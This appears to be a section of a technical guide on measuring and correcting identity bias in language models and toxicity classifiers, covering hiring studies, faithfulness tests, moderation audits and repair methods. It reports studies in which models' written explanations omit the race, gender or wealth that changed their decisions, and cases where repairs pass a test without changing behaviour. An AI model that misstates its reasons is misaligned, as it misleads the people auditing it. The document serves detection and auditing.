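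### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In their main experiments, Karvonen and Marks measured the influence of race and gender by varying the names and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. They asked models whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

With simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models. The researchers then added realistic context: Meta's name, the job locations, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same context. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points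 for some combinations of model, context and instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted everything about diversity from Meta's text.

Part of the increase could come from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of candidates with simple prompts and 40% with realistic ones. A fixed shift in the logit changes more decisions when the acceptance rate is close to 50%. On a logistic curve, the change is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the acceptance rate. This is 0.11 at 87% and 0.24 at 40%, so the same shift would turn a gap of 2 points into one of about 4. The lower acceptance rate would not explain most of the rise to 11 points. A tester can separate this effect from a larger logit shift by reporting logit differences along with interview rates.

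The models also reacted to indirect cues. The researchers replaced the candidates' names with membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the Black colleges. College affiliation could signal things other than race, but the gap shrank greatly when the researchers removed the race direction from the activations, using an edit they had built from separate data.

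This design measures an identity offset, but it doesn't show whether the models give the same experience less weight for one group, which was the complaint against Harvard. Testing that would require a stronger and a weaker version of each résumé under each name.

### Stated and measured reasons

A language model's written explanation can omit a concept that affected its decision, so reading the explanation is not a sufficient test, although it seems easier. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but none of the reasoning for those decisions mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. Its reasoning noted the same long experience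 and military background both times but gave them different weight.

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a measurement in *Walk the Talk?*. They used 30 deliberately ambiguous questions about social stereotypes and 30 medical exam questions, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question:

1. GPT-4o listed the concepts in the question and wrote versions that removed one of them. For the stereotype questions, it also wrote versions that swapped the concept between the two people.
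2. The tested model answered every version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
3. The measured effect of a concept was the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change. It is 0 if the shares of each answer stay the same, and grows as they move apart.
4. The stated effect was the share of explanations that implied the concept had mattered.
5. The faithfulness score was the correlation between measured and stated effects.

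In an introductory example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the genders swapped and everything else unchanged, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. None of its explanations mentioned gender. The divergence for this swap is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42.

One of the stereotype questions described a rich man who was checking an oven and a low-income man who was asking for help, and asked who was generally incompetent:

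| Concept | GPT-3.5, measured | GPT-3.5, stated | GPT-4o, measured | GPT-4o, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected the answers. The effect of wealth isn't necessarily evidence of prejudice, because GPT-4o nearly always answered that it could not tell when the question included the men's wealth. When wealth was left out, it often chose the man asking for help. The researchers suggest that safety training had taught the model to be careful when a question mentions social identity. The divergence measures how much the answers change, but not in which direction, so a tester has to look at the answers to distinguish caution from bias.

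Across all the stereotype questions, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. The 90% credible intervals are wide (for example, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the stereotype questions), so the ranking of the models is uncertain. There is much stronger evidence that the models' explanations leave out influential concepts.

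Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. A language model reads 30 inputs, proposes concepts that might matter, and writes two versions of each input for every concept. A second check, which removed 42% of the concepts, discards those whose versions differ in other ways. The researchers count a concept as a hidden bias if it changes decisions significantly and the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

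The significance test is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose a model accepts the first version and rejects the second in 60 of 1,000 pairs, and does the opposite in 30. The gap is 3 percentage points, and the test statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.0016. This would be significant at the 0.05 level if only one concept were tested, but not if 50 were, because the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/50 = 0.001.

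The search covered seven models and three tasks. In hiring, it found that five models had hidden preferences for female candidates and five had hidden preferences for candidates with Black-sounding names. These preferences were mostly 3 to 5 points. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12% of the cases where its decision changed. To check the method, the researchers planted secret biases in a model through its instructions, and the search found 85% of them. The search can't find a concept that the first model never proposes, and the tester must still decide whether a concept is a legitimate reason.

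### Models behind an interface

These experiments on commercial models needed only the models' answers, which are all that most outsiders can get. Outsiders can therefore still use matched rewrites, including the design with two tones and two groups. If the interface returns no probabilities, the tester can ask the same question many times and use the share of "Yes" answers instead.

The share of "Yes" answers gives an estimate of the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a "Yes", but a precise estimate takes many samples. With 50 answers and a true *p* of 0.9, the standard error of the logit is about 1/√(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47. If all 50 answers are "Yes", the tester learns only that *p* is probably above 0.94 and the logit above about 2.8, so the tester could not detect a shift in the logit from 4 to 6. The tester also has to sample with the platform's own settings.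 If the platform uses a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness, the tester sees only whether the verdict changes.

Repeated sampling has the advantage over the gradient of measuring both ways a concept can act, because it counts verdicts given after whatever reasoning the model wrote.

Asking the model how confident it is doesn't replace sampling. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* asked four models for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each verdict. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, reported at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes.

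If a tester cannot query the system, the system's logged decisions may be enough to compare error rates. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes an audit that did this for a multimodal moderation system, using the logs, correct labels and a list of subgroups. The smallest subgroup had twelve harmless items, so one more false alarm would raise its false positive rate by about 8 percentage points.

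Without access to the activations, a tester can't tell whether a model encodes a concept without using it or doesn't encode it at all, or find the layer where the groups begin to differ. A bias that doesn't appear under one prompt may appear under another, as the hiring results show, so the tester needs to try several realistic prompts.

### Identity groups in recent models

The 2022 study of Detoxify found that even praise of gay people, Black people and Muslims scored high for toxicity. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four models in September 2026 and found much less of this. In the full test suite, GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of the false alarms in the full suite involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. Across 96 harmless templates with the same wording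 for seven groups, most differences in false alarms disappeared, though GLM-5.3-Flash still had an excess of 3.6 points for Black people (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). The sentences come from HateCheck, which has been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

The remaining problem was that Hy4 Preview missed some abuse of women. In 22 of the 30 templates it missed, such as "I really can't stand women like you," it described the sentence about women as personal dislike but the same sentence about other groups as an attack on a protected group. These explanations may not give the real cause of the errors, but replacing "women like you" with "women" could test whether they do.

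Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not solve the problem, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess in abuse that Hy4 missed for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. For immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention, the excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A tester should therefore repeat the whole comparison after any change to the policy and include groups that the policy leaves out.

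Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used real comments instead of templates. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 5,990 comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults or dehumanises its target. The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − β

The left side is the log odds that a model gives rating *k* rather than the next milder one. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is according to human raters, δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question, α is how strongly the model tends to give lower ratings in general, and τₖ is the threshold for rating *k*. β is how much more strongly the model tends to give lower ratings to comments about one particular group. If the model treated every group as human raters do, β would be 0.

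Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 had a β significantly different from 0. All nine models had a lower threshold for rating a comment as hateful when it was about Muslims. Most had a higher threshold for comments about gay people, the reverse of the earlier over-flagging. However, the equation treats the human ratings as correct. If human raters underestimate hatred of Muslims, an accurate model would look oversensitive. People also write different things about each group, so these results can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the comments' content.

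Classifiers still handle reclaimed slurs poorly. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. None of the systems or models agreed reliably with the communities, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

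## Correcting an unfair use and testing again

The pattern of scores in a group test suggests which training data the classifier lacks. In the 2022 sentiment study, Detoxify scored high on praise of gay people, Black people and Muslims, and low on abuse of disabled people. A developer could add examples of both to the training data, labelling the praise harmless and the abuse toxic. Nejadgholi and colleagues proposed using their findings to guide debiasing in this way, but did not retrain the classifier.

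### Matching the data to the fault

Adding only praise to the training data can create a new fault. In the earlier toy example, group A had a sensitivity of 5 for negative sentences and 1 for positive ones. Suppose that retraining on praise lowers the positive figure to −2 and leaves the negative one at 5. The difference between them grows from 4 to 7, so sentiment now counts for much more in comments about group A than in comments about people in general. The repair can still seem to have worked, because the TCAV score for praise drops from 1 to 0, the same as for "These people". To avoid the new fault, the developer should add harmless texts in every tone.

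| Fault | Texts to add |
|---|---|
| The group's name raises the logit whatever the tone | Harmless texts about the group, including sad and angry ones |
| The classifier misses abuse of the group | Labelled abuse of the group, both crude and polite, with some harmless texts so that the name does not become a sign of toxicity |
| Negative sentiment counts for more with one group | Harmless negative texts about that group, such as reports of mistreatment |
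| Negative sentiment is enough for a flag with every group | Harmless negative texts about many groups, including replies that quote an insult to reject it |

Counterfactual data augmentation is a quick fix, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as replacing words for protected attributes, such as gendered pronouns, to create a balanced dataset. As in swap tests, changing the group can change the correct label, so someone should at least read the altered copies of toxic texts.

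Labelled abuse of a small group may be hard to find, so a developer might generate it. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) trained a generator to write toxic text of a chosen class, using neutral texts from a language model to keep its output from drifting in meaning. This gave the best average results of the augmentation methods they compared on four hate speech benchmarks, but those averages don't show whether any particular group benefited. Generated text can also pass on the biases of the model that wrote it. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) tried several remedies, including masking the words that name groups. Masking doesn't suit this repair, because the added texts have to name the group.

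### Letting concept sensitivity choose the data

The COVID-19 study from 2022 went a step further and used concept sensitivity to choose individual training texts. Its classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, was sensitive to explicit anti-Asian abuse but not to most implicit abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues reasoned that more explicit examples would teach it little, so they looked for implicit ones with a score they called Degree of Explicitness:

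1. Take two random examples of explicit anti-Asian abuse and the new tweet.
2. Average the three representations and use the result as a CAV.
3. Compute the TCAV score for the abuse label on random tweets.
4. Repeat with other pairs of explicit examples and average the scores.

Explicit examples alone score close to 1. A new tweet that is also explicit leaves the score there, while an implicit one pulls the CAV away and lowers it. The researchers ranked the 16,000 training tweets in East-Asian Prejudice, added the lowest-scoring ones with their labels to the Wikipedia data, and retrained. For comparison, they also added the tweets that the classifier had labelled with the lowest confidence, which is a standard method. The table shows the best result for each:

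| Tweets added | AUC, East-Asian Prejudice | AUC, COVID-HATE | AUC, Wikipedia | F1, East-Asian Prejudice | F1, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 with the lowest Degree of Explicitness | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 with the lowest confidence | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

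Adding the 3,000 chosen tweets helped more than adding all 16,000 and did not reduce performance on the old data. With either method, adding 6,000 or more tweets substantially reduced performance on Wikipedia comments. A classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice alone had an AUC of 0.94 on that dataset, so the two sources probably conflict. The researchers point out that East-Asian Prejudice labels rude tweets as harmless if they are not hateful towards East Asians, while the Wikipedia data labels rude comments as toxic. A developer should check that new labels follow the old definition before adding them.

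The figures for East-Asian Prejudice are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same test tweets to choose how many to add. It is also unclear how much the CAVs contributed. With a nearly linear head, the sensitivity depends only on the mean logit of the three texts. The explicit examples come from the same pool each time, so a tweet's Degree of Explicitness depends only on its own logit. The method therefore picks the tweets that the classifier scores as least toxic. The paper's analysis fits this, since the classifier labelled low-scoring tweets correctly if they were harmless and missed them if they were abusive. An obvious control would be to add the 3,000 tweets with the lowest toxicity logits.

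This result concerns coverage of a new kind of abuse and is not evidence that the method makes a classifier fairer, because the study did not compare groups. The classifiers updated this way caught many more abusive tweets than those updated by confidence, but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The researchers consider this acceptable where human moderators check every flag. Which harmless tweets were flagged matters for fairness, because the harmless class includes discussions of anti-Asian prejudice and replies that oppose it.

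### Editing the activations

A developer who cannot retrain a model can edit its activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks did this to the four open models in their hiring study. For race, they found the direction *u* from the difference between the average activations for Black and white candidates, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies. They then replaced each activation *r* with

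*r*′ = *r* − (*r* · *u* − *m*)*u*

where *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u*. If the averages are 4 and 2, every candidate gets 3. They made the same edit for gender, and applied both at every token and every layer.

The gaps in interview rates, which had reached 11 percentage points, fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. The directions came from short synthetic prompts but worked on real résumés. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the component to zero instead of to the midpoint damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

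In a toxicity classifier, the same edit could in principle remove both an identity offset and unequal use of sentiment. Suppose again that the logit is *s* + 2*sg*, where *s* is the strength of negative sentiment and *g* is 1 if the comment mentions the group. Fixing *g* at 0.5 makes the logit 2*s* for every comment. But the edit suits only labels that don't depend on whom a comment is about, so it suits Obscene but not Identity Attack. Removing sentiment instead would deprive the classifier of a legitimate signal for every group.

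### Penalising sensitivity during training

Another option is to train the classifier further with a penalty for using the concept. *Concept Distillation* (2023) did this for image classifiers by minimising

*L* = *L*₀ + *λ*|cos *θ*|

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary training loss, *θ* is the angle between its gradient and the CAV, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0 when the gradient and the CAV are at right angles, in which case a small step along the CAV has no effect. Using 1 − |cos *θ*| as the penalty instead makes the classifier more sensitive to the concept.

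In *KTCR*, Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024) used the second version to make a RoBERTa classifier more sensitive to implicit anti-Asian hate, with examples chosen by Degree of Explicitness. When the classifier had seen only Wikipedia comments, the extra loss raised F1 on East-Asian Prejudice from 0.27 to 0.61, but the AUC stayed around 0.68. The classifier flagged more of the new abuse without getting much better at telling it from harmless tweets, an effect similar to lowering the threshold. With 3,000 chosen tweets also in the training data, F1 reached 0.72 and the AUC 0.81, compared with 0.61 and 0.81 for augmented data without the extra loss. The AUC was highest, at 0.91, when the researchers added a larger set of tweets balanced between hateful and harmless. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore seems to have come from the added data.

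Neither version quite suits a fairness repair, because sentiment should count, but equally for each group. A better penalty, which neither study tried, would be the squared difference between the classifier's sensitivity to sentiment for a group and its sensitivity for people in general.

### Routing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the classifier. For text, it might first score a comment for negative tone, insult, threat and quotation, then compute toxicity as a weighted sum of those scores. The weight on negative tone is a single visible number that applies to every group, so the model seems to rule out using that concept unequally.

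The weakness is leakage, which means that a concept score can carry information its name does not suggest. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls this the most fundamental drawback of models that learn concepts from labels. If the model gives higher scores for negative tone to comments about Muslims, the unequal treatment has only moved from the visible weight to the part that computes the scores. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor using only the true concepts. If that predictor would reach 85% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, the extra 5 points must come from other information. Correcting a concept by hand may then make the model less accurate, because the correction also removes that information.

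*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) found that a model for recognising actions in photographs leaked gender through its concepts. Most of the concepts were objects or places, such as "kettle" and "beach", yet the model amplified gender bias almost as much as an ordinary network (8.2% against 8.7%) and was less accurate (41.5% against 44.1%). When the researchers removed the concepts most associated with gender and retrained the model, it leaked gender through the remaining ones. They cut bias by 28%, with little loss of accuracy, by keeping only the strongest concepts for each image and training the model against a second network trained to predict gender. The second network requires gender labels.

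### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs on image classifiers that had learned a misleading feature, such as a watermark that usually accompanied smiling faces. They divided the images into four groups by class and by the misleading feature. The table averages their results over nine versions of five datasets, using correct group labels for the methods that need them:

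| Repair | What it does | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 22% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with large errors | 71% | 48% |
| P-ClArC | Projects the feature out of the activations | 75% | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the feature's CAV | 79% | 61% |
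| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds altered images with checked labels | 84% | 63% |

The most successful method generates changed images that flip the classifier's decision, and a teacher checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the image is added to the training data with its original label. A text developer could do the same with rewritten comments and human raters. In the study, the teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, used in place of a human expert, which probably made the checking more consistent than it would be in practice.

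The sensitivity penalty did well on average, but small changes in its settings produced very different classifiers, and the validation data were often little use for choosing between them. Most of the datasets had only eight training images and two validation images in each of the smallest groups. Projection took less computation and improved the classifier on every dataset.

Delzer and Bender caution that their results may not carry over to text. The misleading features in their experiments also should have had no influence, whereas sentiment should have some. However, groups can be easier to find in text. Their automatic method for finding groups often failed on images, but a developer can find many comments about Muslims by searching for the word "Muslim".

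### Why the retest must be different

A developer who repairs a classifier until it passes a test can no longer rely on that test, because a score can improve without a matching change in behaviour. For example, *Deep Concept Removal* (2023), which penalises the length of an unscaled CAV, notes that a network can shrink the CAV just by making its activations larger, and later layers can then scale them back down.

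A sensitivity penalty has a similar loophole. Suppose the logit is −2 for all mildly negative comments and 1 for all harsher ones. The gradient is 0 for nearly every comment, so the classifier incurs almost no penalty, but rewriting a comment in a harsher tone can still raise its logit by 3. Measures of leakage can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of concept bottleneck model had almost no leakage by two published measures because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

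Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that a process is fair. They cite research showing that a discriminatory model can be built so that SHAP and LIME produce fair-looking explanations of it. A developer may cause the same effect unintentionally by tuning a model against one explanation score.

Templates are another risk. If "Gay people are wonderful" was in the added training data, a low logit for that sentence may reflect only its wording. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan in which removing a race direction from two language models roughly halved their bias but generalised poorly to other prompt templates. A retest should therefore include the following:

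1. **New texts.** Before the repair, set aside sentence forms, adjectives and real comments that nobody will use for training or for choosing settings. Include groups that the repair did not target.
2. **New CAVs.** Compute them again from the repaired classifier, at several layers. Retraining can move a concept to a different direction, so a low score with the old CAV may mean only that the CAV is out of date.
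3. **A different kind of test.** If the repair used CAVs, rewrite real comments in two tones and for two groups, and compare the logits. If it used rewrites, include some by other writers.
4. **Outcomes for each group.** Compare false positive and true positive rates before and after the repair, at the platform's own threshold and on the original test data. Fewer false alarms about Muslims may come with more missed abuse of them.

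The retest should use the acceptable gap that the tester wrote down before the first test. If the classifier still exceeds that gap and the developer uses the failures to guide another repair, the texts in that retest become development data, and the next retest needs new texts.
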